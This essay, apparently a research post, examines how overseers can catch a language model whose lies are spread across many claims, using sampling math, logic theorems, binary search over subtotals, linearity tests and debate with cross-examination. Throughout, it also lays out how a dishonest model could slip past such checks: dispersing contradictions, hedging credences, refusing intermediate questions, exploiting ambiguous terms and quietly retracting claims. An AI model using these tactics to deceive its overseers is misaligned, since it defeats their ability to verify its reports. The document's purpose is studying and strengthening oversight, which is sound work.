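Overseers rarely have time to compare every claim in a long report with every other. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims and the overseer picks 100 at random and checks them perfectly, so that any contradiction among those 100 comes to light. The overseer will find a particular contradictory pair only if both claims are in the sample, which has a probability of:

100/1,000 × 99/999 ≈ 0.0099

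This is about 1%, and each further claim in the set multiplies it by roughly one tenth. The table gives the result for minimal contradictory sets of several sizes, along with the highest credence that all the claims in the set can share.

| Claims in the set | Highest shared credence | Chance that a random 100 of 1,000 claims include the whole set | Sample needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
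| 2 | 50% | 1 in 101 | 708 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 1 in 1,028 | 794 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 15 billion | 934 |
| 13 | 92.3% | 1 in 21 trillion | 949 |
| 20 | 95% | 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ | 967 |

Hiring more inspectors hardly helps if each of them works alone. Ten inspectors who each take a different hundred claims will read the whole report between them, but the chance that one of them gets all thirteen claims about the shipments is about 1 in 2 trillion. The inspectors need to compare notes and know which ones to compare.

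These figures are for one particular contradictory set, and a report may contain many. If it contained 100 separate contradictory pairs, a sample of 100 claims would include about one of them on average. Reaching the same average with sets of ten claims would take some 15 billion different contradictory sets. A report of a thousand claims could contain that many, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them, but the claims would have to conflict in a great many combinations.

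An overseer can also choose claims by subject. Pulling out every sentence about shipments would bring all thirteen claims together. Random sampling is therefore close to the worst case for the overseer, and a contradiction is hardest to find when the claims that form it don't appear to be about the same subject.

Reading a report in order has a similar weakness. Thimm (2015), in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement*, considers collections of claims too large for a program to examine as a whole. In the simplest approach, the program goes through the collection repeatedly, checking only the claims inside a moving window. A window that holds fewer claims than a contradictory set can never contain the whole set, no matter how many passes the program makes.

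Thimm's own measure avoids this limitation. It is the smallest number of consistent stories needed for every claim to be true in at least one of them, minus one. For the shipments, two stories are enough. All the monthly claims are true in a year when every shipment weighed 89 tonnes, and the claim about the total is true in a year when every shipment weighed slightly more than 91. The score is 1, the same as for a direct contradiction between two claims, so spreading the contradiction over many claims does not lower it. Thimm concluded from experiments that an approximation of the measure is practical for large collections of claims, though someone must first translate them into logical notation.

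### A false claim that nobody can identify

An overseer who finds the contradiction among the thirteen claims still can't tell from logic alone which of them are false, just as with the backup, the update and the alarm. The problem is worse here because there are more claims.

An inconsistency spread over thirteen claims gives the overseer thirteen claims to investigate, rather than the two in a contradictory pair. Up to twelve of the thirteen may be true, so penalizing the model equally for all of them could mostly penalize true statements. Debates between models have a similar problem with obfuscated arguments, where both sides may detect that there is an error but neither can locate it.

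Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, propose a rule for dividing blame for a contradiction among the claims involved. Each claim in a minimal contradictory set of n claims receives a score of 1/n, and a claim in several such sets receives the sum of its scores. In the report on shipments, every claim scores 1/13, so the scores don't help the overseer choose among the claims.

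The rule is more useful when there is a second contradiction. Suppose the model also states that the March shipment filled six 20-tonne trucks, which makes 120 tonnes and contradicts its claim that the shipment weighed less than 90 tonnes. That weight claim now belongs to a set of thirteen and a set of two, so its share of the blame is 1/13 + 1/2, or about 0.58. The claim about the trucks gets 0.5, and the other twelve stay at 0.08. Withdrawing the March weight claim would resolve both contradictions.

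The overseer should look at the March records first. But the shares of blame aren't probabilities, and a model could have told the truth about March and made up the trucks and the total. This rule gives larger contradictory sets less weight because Hunter and Konieczny regard them as less serious inconsistencies. That may be reasonable for someone cleaning up a database, but an overseer looking for lies has no reason to think a lie matters less because the contradiction it causes involves many claims.

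### How many claims a contradiction can need

The thirteen claims about the shipments concern twelve quantities, one for each month. A contradiction of this kind can't involve more than thirteen claims, however many the model makes about the same twelve quantities. This follows from a geometric theorem that Eduard Helly discovered in 1913.

Helly's theorem applies to convex claims. A claim is convex if, whenever two situations fit it, every situation on the straight line between them fits it too. "The March shipment weighed less than 90 tonnes" is convex, because any weight between two weights below 90 is also below 90. "The total was 1,100 tonnes" is also convex. By the theorem, if a finite number of convex claims about d quantities can't all be true, then some group of at most d + 1 of them can't all be true either.

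The theorem is easy to check for a single quantity. Suppose a model makes many statements about when a backup finished, each giving a range of times, and any two of the ranges overlap. The range that starts last must start before any of the others ends, so its starting time lies in every range and all the statements can be true. So if the statements can't all be true, two of them must contradict each other, and comparing them in pairs is enough. With two quantities, the checker may need to compare three claims at once, and with twelve, as in the shipments example, it may need to compare thirteen.

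This limit is useful to an overseer who asks many questions about a few quantities. It is less useful for a long report, because the limit rises with every new quantity. Further questions can also shrink a contradiction, for example by getting the model to commit to a total for the first six months.

Claims that use "or" or "not" often aren't convex, and the limit fails for those that aren't. Suppose a model states that a shipment consisted of between one and ten crates, and answers ten other questions by saying that the number wasn't one, wasn't two, and so on up to ten. These eleven claims concern a single quantity and can't all be true, but any ten of them can be true together. They have the same structure as the lottery, with crate numbers instead of tickets.

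### Sparse and dense links

Many reports consist mostly of claims about yes-or-no facts, such as whether a valve was open or a pump was running. One claim might be that at least one of three things was true: valve 3 was open, pump 7 was running, or the alarm was off. This rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of those facts. How widely a contradiction can be spread across such claims depends on how many of them involve the same facts.

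Claims that overlap too little cannot contradict one another. *Satisfiability of Almost Disjoint CNF Formulas* (2008) gives a result by Tovey that covers claims of this form. If every claim concerns k facts and no fact appears in more than k claims, all the claims can be true together. For k = 3, any m claims contain 3m mentions of facts, and each fact accounts for at most three of them, so the claims involve at least m different facts. By Hall's marriage theorem, each claim can then be assigned a fact of its own. Settling that fact the way the claim requires makes the claim true, and these choices never conflict because no two claims have the same assigned fact.

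If any two claims can share at most one fact, contradictions are possible but need more claims. When each claim concerns two facts, the smallest contradiction takes six claims, rather than the four needed without this restriction. When each claim concerns more than two facts, the known examples of contradictions take an enormous number of claims.

Randomly generated claims show how dispersed a contradiction can become. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no facts and 6,000 claims, each of which rules out one random combination of three random facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to settle all the facts, and any one of them has a 7/8 chance of fitting each claim. The expected number of ways that fit all 6,000 claims is:

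2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷

The claims together are almost certainly inconsistent, but small groups of them generally aren't. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* uses Hall's theorem again to explain why. Random claims seldom overlap much, so a small group of them nearly always involves at least as many facts as claims, and each claim can have a fact of its own.

Chvátal and Szemerédi proved the best-known result about such collections. *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Chan and Molloy, 2012) explains that it concerns resolution, a method of proof that derives new claims by combining earlier ones two at a time. When the number of claims is a fixed multiple of the number of facts, the length of the shortest resolution proof of the contradiction almost always grows exponentially with the number of facts. *The Resolution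 Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Molloy and Salavatipour, 2006) describes a key step in most proofs of such results, which is to show that every part of the collection involving less than some fixed fraction of the facts is consistent. A contradiction in a collection twice as large can therefore be expected to involve about twice as many facts. However, the theorem concerns very large collections and doesn't give a useful figure for 1,000 facts.

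Sparse links don't always hide a contradiction. Chan and Molloy showed that random collections of claims fall into two broad classes, depending on the kinds of claim they contain. In one class, proofs of a contradiction remain exponentially long however many claims there are per fact. In the other, once there are enough claims per fact, a short proof almost always exists and a program can find it quickly. Claims about only two facts, such as "if the pump was running, the valve was open," belong to the second class because they form long chains that a program can follow. A checker that only compares claims in pairs would still miss a contradiction at the end of such a chain.

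Densely linked claims are much easier for an overseer to check. In *Testing Satisfiability*, Alon and Shapira consider n facts and a collection of claims that each concern k of them. They call the collection ε-far from consistent if at least εnᵏ claims must be removed to make the rest consistent. The overseer can check such a collection by picking facts at random and looking only at the claims that concern no other facts. If the sample is large enough, these claims contradict one another with a probability of at least 3/4. The sample size needed depends on ε, k and how many values each fact can take, but not on n. A consistent collection never causes a false alarm, because every part of it is consistent.

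The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds because it can require a large sample. For yes-or-no facts taken three at a time, the original bound is 400/ε² facts, or 40,000 when ε is 0.1. Blais and Seth (2024) proved a much smaller bound in *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas with Applications in Property Testing*. Their bound is roughly kq³/ε facts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where q is the number of facts per claim and k is the number of possible values per fact.

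A more serious difficulty is that most reports are far too sparse. With 1,000 facts, three facts per claim and ε at 0.01, a collection must contain at least ten million claims to be ε-far from consistent. An overseer who can question a model may be able to get a dense set of claims by picking a few dozen facts and asking about every combination of three. But the answers also have to be far from consistent. The report on shipments becomes consistent if the model withdraws a single claim, so it is as close to consistent as an inconsistent report can be. The theorem therefore doesn't help against a model that has told a single lie, only against one whose answers conflict in many places.

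Even an overseer who has collected every claim may be unable to check whether they are consistent. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### How well models find dispersed contradictions

The checker is often a language model, and researchers have tested how well such models find contradictions that involve more than two statements. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example of three statements about a train: it arrives at 8 a.m. or 9 a.m., it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

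The researchers built two collections of small groups of statements. The first consists of questions and answers about pictures, and every inconsistent group in it contains two answers that directly contradict each other. In one group, for example, a desk is brown according to one answer and pink according to another. The researchers made the second collection by applying rules of logic to ordinary sentences, and some of its contradictions appear only when a checker considers more than two statements together. They also merged up to four groups into one to make larger tests.

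GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given each group as a whole and asked whether it was consistent. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.926 on the first collection and 0.710 on the second. Macro-F1 averages performance on consistent and inconsistent groups and has a maximum of 1. A checker that called every group inconsistent would score 0.416.

When GPT-4o instead compared the statements two at a time, its scores fell to 0.566 and 0.493. Comparing pairs can't reveal a contradiction like the one about the train, but that doesn't explain the low score on the first collection, where every contradiction is between two statements. Comparing pairs also causes false alarms, because a group of N statements has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and wrongly flagging any one of them marks the whole group as inconsistent. A group of 13 statements has 78 pairs. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs and its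 mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag more than half of all consistent groups of that size.

Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to give every group a number, its energy, that should be low for consistent groups and high for inconsistent ones. The training penalty for a consistent group C and an inconsistent group I was:

max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

The penalty is zero only if the inconsistent group's energy is higher by at least the margin α. The small model scored 0.981 on the second collection after training on similar groups, but only 0.432 after training on the first collection alone, about as well as a checker that calls everything inconsistent. It had evidently learned to recognize particular kinds of contradiction, and an overseer can't count on knowing in advance which kind a dishonest model's answers will contain.

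Another of their experiments is closer to a consistency check on a model. They asked GPT-4o related questions about cause and effect, each in a separate query, and compared the answers using fixed rules. The answers were consistent in 51.1% of the groups. When they showed GPT-4o its own answers together and asked whether they were consistent, it identified 39.2% of the inconsistent groups, while the small model identified 54.8%.

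The researchers also tested whether a checker could pick out the faulty statement. GPT-4o identified exactly the right statements in 73.4% of cases and the small model in 92.3%. But they ran this test only on groups from the first collection with exactly one statement whose removal would restore consistency. The claim that the desk is pink is easy to identify because it contradicts both answers that make the desk brown. Logic alone could not single out one statement in a minimal contradictory set like the one about the shipments.

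Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o and would probably score much higher on these tests. But the groups of statements were small. In the first collection, the original groups averaged three or four statements and never had more than six, so the experiments don't show how performance changes when a contradiction needs thirteen statements or when its parts are hundreds of pages apart.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a fact in the English Wikipedia contradicts something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. In one case, a table in one article dated the creation of a French dukedom 23 years before the date given elsewhere. A fact-checker who stopped at the first passage that supported a date would miss the contradiction.

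Semnani and colleagues built a program in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages related to a fact, checks whether they contradict it, and uses what it has found to decide what to search for next. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else. That is a rate of 3.3%, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points either way at 99% confidence. They treat this rate as a minimum because the program may have missed some contradictions. Even the lower end of the range would mean tens of millions of inconsistent facts across Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors mostly aren't trying to deceive anyone, so these results are something like a real-life preface paradox.

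The program was more useful for helping people find inconsistencies than for detecting them on its own. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with other tools of their choice. But on a set of 478 test facts, the best automatic system had an AUROC of only 75.1%, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times out of four. Guessing would do so half the time. The system's errors included treating two people with the same name as one person and mistaking rounded figures for contradictions. These tests also used GPT-4o.

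The annotators who labeled the test facts could be sure only of the inconsistent ones. One contradictory passage is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent would require checking it against the entire encyclopedia. The annotators had reviewed an average of 21 passages for each fact they labeled consistent.

More than half of the contradictions in the labeled set were disagreements about numbers, many of them off by one. Only 2.7% were logical contradictions that readers had to infer from indirect statements. Dispersed contradictions may be rare in Wikipedia, but the search may also have missed them, because it started each time with a single fact and looked for passages that might refute it. That method suits contradictions between two passages. A claim about one month's shipment would probably pass such a search, since no other single claim in the report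 refutes it.

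## Asking about intermediate conclusions

An overseer who can ask further questions can reduce a contradiction among thirteen claims to a contradiction among three. In the report on shipments, the model stated that each of twelve monthly shipments weighed less than 90 tonnes and that together they weighed 1,100 tonnes. An intermediate conclusion is a statement that follows from some of a model's claims and that the overseer can ask the model about. For the shipments, the useful intermediate conclusions are about running totals, so the overseer can ask whether the first i shipments together weighed no more than 90 × i tonnes.

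When i is 0, the answer must be yes, because zero shipments weigh zero tonnes. When i is 12, it must be no, because the model has already given a total of 1,100 tonnes, which is more than 1,080. If the model answers yes or no for every month in between, its answer must change from yes to no somewhere. The overseer can find the change by asking about the middle of the range, then about the middle of whichever half starts with a yes and ends with a no, and so on.

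Suppose the model says yes for six months (540 tonnes), no for nine (810 tonnes), yes for seven (630 tonnes) and no for eight (720 tonnes). It has now made these three statements:

- The first seven shipments together weighed no more than 630 tonnes.
- The August shipment weighed less than 90 tonnes.
- The first eight shipments together weighed more than 720 tonnes.

Any two of these can be true, but not all three. Other answers would have moved the contradiction to another month without removing it.

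Each question halves the range, so twelve months take at most four questions. A chain of n steps takes about log₂(n) questions, or about ten for a thousand steps and twenty for a million. A model that keeps giving definite answers therefore gains very little by spreading a contradiction over more claims, because the overseer needs only one more question when the number of claims doubles.

Adding up the months would also reveal the contradiction, but it would leave thirteen claims to investigate. If the model gives true running totals, the search always ends at one of the original false claims. With true totals for seven and eight months, for example, the August claim would have to be the false one. If the model lies about the running totals too, the false statement might be one of the new answers, but the overseer has only three statements to compare with the company's records. The overseer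 also doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand, since it is ordinary to ask for subtotals of a long list of figures.

### Why suitable questions exist

Running totals suit the shipments because the contradiction is about a sum. A theorem that William Craig proved in 1957 shows that other contradictions have suitable intermediate conclusions too. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and," "or," "not," "all" and "some." If two statements can't both be true, there is a third statement, called a Craig interpolant, that follows from one, contradicts the other and uses only vocabulary the two share (ten Cate and Comer, 2025, *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*).

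Suppose the claims about January to June form one group, and the claims about July to December and the total form the other. The interpolant "The first six shipments together weighed no more than 540 tonnes" follows from the first group and contradicts the second. It doesn't mention July or any later month, because the first group contains nothing about them. When a contradiction depends on background knowledge such as arithmetic, the interpolant may also need terms from that background.

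*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes sequences of interpolants. A sequence begins with a trivially true statement and ends with a contradiction, and each later statement follows from the one before it and one more of the original claims. A model that gives definite answers has to accept the first statement and reject the last. So the halving argument works for any contradictory set of claims for which the overseer has such a sequence.

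For claims about sums and limits, the overseer can read the sequence off a proof of the contradiction. Let x₁ to x₁₂ be the weights of the shipments. According to the model's claims, 90 − x₁ is at least zero, and so is the corresponding figure for every other month. The total minus 1,100 is also at least zero. But adding all thirteen figures gives:

(90 − x₁) + … + (90 − x₁₂) + (x₁ + … + x₁₂ − 1,100) = −20

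The first six months contribute 540 minus their combined weight to this sum, which gives the question to ask at six months. Rümmer shows that the same method produces an interpolant for any contradictory set of linear inequalities, though some of the inequalities may first need to be multiplied by a constant.

Some contradictions that are hard to see across a whole set of claims are easy to break into smaller ones. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a chain of claims whose consistency depends on every claim to explain why a language model that judges them all at once may go wrong. In an everyday version, a model might say for each of 100 days whether someone switched a valve between open and closed, and add that the valve ended in the position it started in. The report is contradictory if the number of switches is odd,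 and changing any one of the daily claims would make it consistent. An overseer can ask whether the valve was in its original position after 50 days, then keep halving the stretch of days that contains the contradiction. It takes at most seven questions to find a day whose claim conflicts with the model's answers.

Craig's theorem doesn't guarantee that the intermediate conclusion will be short. Ten Cate and Comer give a result that no computable function of the lengths of two statements bounds the length of their shortest interpolant. If the statements are inconsistent, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually prove it, but nobody can calculate in advance how long the search will take. An interpolant has to express whatever in one group of statements conflicts with the other group. In the shipments example, a single number is enough. If an overseer split the 6,000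 random claims about 1,000 yes-or-no facts into two halves, both halves would involve nearly all of the facts, and the interpolant might be much too long to ask as a question.

### The same questions put to a hedger

Suppose the model hedges by giving each of the thirteen claims a credence of 12/13, the highest credence they can all coherently have. As before, it assigns equal probability to thirteen versions of the year, and twelve of them each include a single heavy shipment of 121 tonnes.

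The first six shipments weighed more than 540 tonnes only in the six versions that put the heavy shipment in the first half of the year. The model therefore gives a credence of 7/13, or 54%, to the statement that they weighed no more than 540. Its credence in the running statement for i months is:

1 − i/13

The hedger's credence in the running statement falls by 1/13 with each month, to 31% after nine months and 8% after twelve. Each step is coherent. If a model has credence p in one running statement and doubt d about the next month's claim, its credence in the next running statement must be at least p − d. The hedger's doubt about each month's claim is 1/13, so its credence may fall by that much each time.

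The overseer finds no contradiction but learns what the hedging implies. The hedging model gives only a 1/13 chance that all twelve monthly claims are true and no chance that all thirteen claims are, so it avoids contradicting itself by admitting that the report contains an error. The report is still useful to someone who only wants to know about the March shipment, since the model is 92% sure of that claim, but not to someone who needs every claim to be right.

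Halving also works with credences if the model is surer of its claims than coherence allows. Suppose it is 99% sure of each of the thirteen claims. Its credence in the running statement starts at 100% and can be at most 1% after twelve months, because by then the statement conflicts with the stated total. The credence therefore falls by at least 99 points, an average of at least 8.25 a month, but a 1% doubt about each claim allows a fall of only one point a month. After each answer, the overseer keeps the part of the range with the steeper average fall. The overseer needs at most four questions to find a month in which the credence drops by at least 8.25 points, and the three probabilities involved are incoherent.

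With a thousand steps instead of twelve, the average fall would be only a tenth of a percentage point, and a model that was 99% sure of every claim could answer every question coherently. Dispersion therefore protects a model only if it can also hedge, though in a long enough chain a very slight hedge on each claim is enough.

### The linearity test

A second case involves far more possible answers. Suppose a model claims to know which of 20 switches in a building are on. The overseer can name any of the 2²⁰ (about a million) groups of switches and ask whether the number that are on is odd or even.

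The overseer picks two groups at random and asks about each, then asks about the switches that belong to exactly one of them. If the first two answers are the same, the third must be "even," and if they differ, it must be "odd." A switch in both groups is counted twice, which doesn't affect whether the total is odd. The computer scientists Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld invented this test. Mathematicians call a full set of answers linear if it passes for every pair of groups.

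Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that if yes-or-no answers of this kind differ from every linear set of answers on at least a share e of the questions, each test fails with probability at least e. When e is 5%, the chance of passing 100 independent tests is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. They also cite an earlier bound of 3e − 6e², which is stronger for small deviations. For a 5% deviation, it gives a failure probability of at least 13.5% per test, so 36 tests would be enough to keep the chance of passing below 0.6%.

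Random sampling had almost no chance of finding the contradiction in the shipments report because only one group of claims was contradictory. With the switches, each answer belongs to about half a million triples, and a false answer conflicts with the other two in nearly all of its triples if those two are true. The overseer has this advantage only because the model has to answer about any group of switches, including groups it has never mentioned.

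The test detects inconsistency but not falsehood, so a model that invents a setting for the 20 switches and answers every question accordingly will always pass. According to the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a high pass rate shows that the answers are close to some linear function, but not which one. The switches have about a million possible settings, each giving a different linear function, and only one of them is correct.

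Rare lies are also hard to find with random questions. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) notes that detecting a deviation in a fraction e of the answers requires about 1/e questions. If the model lied about one of the million groups, the overseer would need about 350,000 random tests on average to find the lie. But an overseer who cares about that group can include it in a test, and the model would almost certainly fail the first such test. The lecture notes also describe how to correct the answer. The overseer picks a second group at random, asks about it and about the switches in exactly one of the two groups, and combines the answers. If 5% of a model's answers depart from an otherwise true account, this gives the true answer at least 90% of the time.

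### Which claims to chain

The halving argument depends on the overseer knowing which claims belong together, and in a long report the overseer may not know. Splitting the report in two and checking each half separately may not help, because both halves can be consistent if each contains some of the thirteen claims about shipments.

He and colleagues deal with this by using QuickXplain, an existing algorithm, to find a minimal contradictory set. When neither half of a report is contradictory alone, the algorithm keeps one half fixed while it removes claims from the other that are not needed for the contradiction, then does the reverse. With a perfect judge of consistency, finding a contradictory set of k claims among n takes a number of checks proportional to k log n. For thirteen claims in a thousand, that is about 130 checks, ignoring constant factors.

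But their judge is a language model, and they warn that its judgments may become less reliable as the number of interacting claims grows. The search checks the largest groups first, so an early error could end it immediately. Even an overseer who knows which claims conflict still has to work out the intermediate conclusions, which are obvious for a sum but may not be for other kinds of claim. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Asking about intermediate conclusions works best when the overseer already knows how the facts of the subject relate to each other, as an accountant does with a set of figures.

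### When the model won't give a definite answer

A model may answer "I don't know" when asked about the total for the first six months. This is odd if it stands by its claims for each of those months, because together they imply that the total was below 540 tonnes. But the answer doesn't contradict those claims, and it stops the overseer from halving the range at that point.

The overseer can ask about another month instead. Some debugging tools work this way. They search for a fault by asking the programmer whether intermediate results are correct, and if the programmer answers "I don't know," they ask about a different result (Insa and Silva, 2011, *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*).

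One refusal leaves only a small gap. Suppose the model answers yes for three months and no for nine, but refuses to answer for four through eight. The smallest contradiction then contains eight claims: the two running totals and the six monthly claims for April to September. In general, if the model refuses k questions in a row between a yes and a no, it leaves a contradictory set of k + 3 claims. To keep the contradiction spread over all thirteen original claims, it would have to refuse all eleven questions between zero and twelve months. An overseer may want to penalize such refusals, but that would also penalize honest models that are uncertain.

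### Changing meanings and quiet retractions

The three statements about August contradict each other only if their words mean the same thing each time. If a ship left on 31 July and arrived on 2 August, the model could say that it counted shipments by departure date for the monthly figures and by arrival date for the running totals. The overseer can ask for a definition before asking for any figures, or question saved copies of the model about what it meant. The model's answers determine where the search ends, so a model that understands the procedure could steer the search toward an ambiguous month. An overseer therefore can't assume that an ambiguity elsewhere in the report is harmless.

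A model might also change its position without saying so. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had language models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked a separate copy of the conversation which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns on average, yet a checking program found no contradictions in its games. These are older models, but the result shows that a model can answer consistently without having a settled position.

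This freedom wouldn't help a model questioned about the shipments. The early answers in the guessing game left several numbers possible, but in the shipment report the model has committed to every monthly limit and to the total before the questions begin. The halving argument depends on what the model has said, even if the model doesn't believe it or its beliefs change between questions.

The linearity test is more vulnerable, because it assumes that every possible question has one fixed answer. A model that sees all three questions together can make up the first two answers and choose the third to fit. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes a version that puts each question to a separate respondent, who must answer without seeing the other two. If the answers can depend on which questions the overseer asks together, the known guarantee is weaker. For one such case, *Toward Probabilistic Checking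 against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (2020) cites a bound that worsens exponentially with the number of questions the overseer can ask at once.

To prevent quiet retractions, the overseer needs a record that the model can't alter. Some systems for outsourcing computation have one built in. *Specular* (2022) describes a method in which a client gives the same computation to two servers, at least one of which is honest. If their results differ, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps, as with the shipments, to find the first one where they disagree. Each server sends a short code calculated from its intermediate result, so it can't later pass off a different result as the original. The client then carries out the disputed step itself to see which server was wrong. For a single model, a complete transcript serves the same purpose as the codes, but the overseer needs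 outside evidence to settle the disputed step.

The model can still retract a claim openly, and might withdraw a true one to protect a lie. Suppose the total of 1,100 tonnes is false and the model says it was mistaken about August. The other eleven shipments weighed less than 990 tonnes together, so for the total to hold, the August shipment must have weighed more than 110. The retraction makes the report consistent, but it commits the model to a claim that the overseer can check against the August records.

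### Honest mistakes

The same questions would catch a model that had honestly misread one figure. People mostly use such searches to find innocent errors.

Insa and Silva give the example of a short program that should sort the numbers 1 and 3 but returns them in the wrong order. After four questions to the programmer about intermediate results, the debugging tool identifies the faulty line, which uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than or equal to." Insa and Silva also tested search strategies on 28 programs, placing the fault at every possible point in turn. In a program with 4,619 intermediate results, the halving strategies needed about 12 questions on average, which is close to log₂(4,619). Going through the results one by one took about 2,300.

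A program's intermediate results form a branching tree, and there may be no single question that splits the tree in half. For one program with 1,357 intermediate results, the best strategy needed about 59 questions, whereas halving the results each time would have taken only about 10 (log₂ 1,357). An overseer questioning a model about a complicated argument could have the same difficulty.

Researchers also use binary search to find the first wrong step in a language model's mathematical reasoning. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a faster version that chooses its starting point based on the problem's difficulty. The search can show where the reasoning went wrong, but not whether the model knew about the error.

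## Cross-examination and debate between models

An overseer who asks about intermediate conclusions has to decide which question to ask next, and that can take more knowledge of the subject than the overseer has. Debate gives this job to a second model. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models give competing answers to a question and argue for them in front of a human judge, and training rewards the model that the judge picks as the winner. When one debater supports its answer with several smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and the debate continues about that claim alone. After enough rounds, the disputed claim should be simple enough for the judge to settle without understanding the rest of the argument.

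Debate helps an overseer only if honest debaters usually win. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 on experiments in which people played the debaters. They argued over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

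### Pinning a debater down

The early debates had no fixed structure, and the dishonest debater could often get away with ignoring a question, pretending not to understand it or replying with another question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably reach the right answer.

The group therefore introduced a fixed format. Each debater lists the claims that support its answer, and the other debater objects to particular claims. The next round is about one of those claims and the objection to it. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The format stopped debaters from changing the subject, but it made another problem, ambiguity, more obvious.

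Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says that there are five and offers two supporting claims:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The debater can answer a challenge to the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, and a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Either defense works, because "between" can include both ends of a range. But the debater has then counted 5 twice, so adding three and two doesn't give the number of primes up to 10. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one claim is false. The debate follows only one claim, so the judge never sees both uses of 5.

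When only one word is unclear, such as "between", an honest debater can easily ask what it means before choosing a claim to challenge. But in the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it, and several other phrases were just as ambiguous. Debaters had about 250 characters per statement, too few to define every phrase. The judge couldn't just penalize ambiguity either, because the honest debater's statements were also ambiguous.

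The group's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says that both ranges include 5, the opponent attacks the addition. If it says that only one range does, the claim about the other range is false.

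A debater might try to avoid this by not settling on a meaning, so that its copies answer at random. But the opponent can question several copies separately. If five copies are each equally likely to give either of two meanings, the chance that all five give the one the debater now needs is 1/32, or about 3%. If any copy gives the other meaning, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The debater does better to settle its meanings at the start, but then the opponent can look for the claim that those meanings make false.

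A copy could also refuse to commit, for example by replying that the question is badly framed. Such a reply puts the model at a disadvantage in a debate, though not in a consistency check, because a debater needs definite claims to support its answer. If the debater later relies on a claim that its copy refused to endorse, the opponent can quote the refusal. This is probably the best reason to expect debate to handle evasive answers better than a list of prepared questions does. The researchers were hopeful, but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed.

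In cross-examination, an honest debater's copies may disagree about a sufficiently obscure question, so the judge has to decide which discrepancies matter. The researchers also suspected that the game has no stable solution. If both debaters are copies of one model, each would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own saved copies, even though the opponent and the saved copies are all the same model. People can't be copied, so one of the group's substitutes in human debates was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

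### Probabilities in a debate

Honest debaters also need a way to say that they are unsure. If the judge prefers whichever probability turns out closer to the truth, a debater who says 99.99% will, in 98% of cases, beat an honest one who says 98%. Barnes and Christiano's group therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best by reporting their actual confidence.

Another of their rules bears directly on dispersed inconsistency. A debater may know that two of its opponent's claims can't both be true without knowing which one is false. Giving each claim 50% doesn't convey that they conflict. The group therefore had debaters state each probability assuming that the answers given to the opponent's earlier questions are right. The debater can then give 50% to the first claim and 0% to the second.

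The same rule would expose the hedger in the shipments example, who gives each of thirteen contradictory claims a credence of 12/13. Suppose the hedger is asked about the claims one at a time, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The hedger would have to express more doubt with each answer, going from 12/13 to 11/12 to 10/11 and so on, down to 1/2 for the twelfth claim and zero for the thirteenth.

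### When 50% is the winning answer

Hedging can still win a debate if the debaters have no way to make larger claims. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple mathematical model in which debaters can only reveal individual facts, and always truthfully. The debaters give their answers, then take turns revealing facts, and whoever's answer is closer to the judge's final credence wins.

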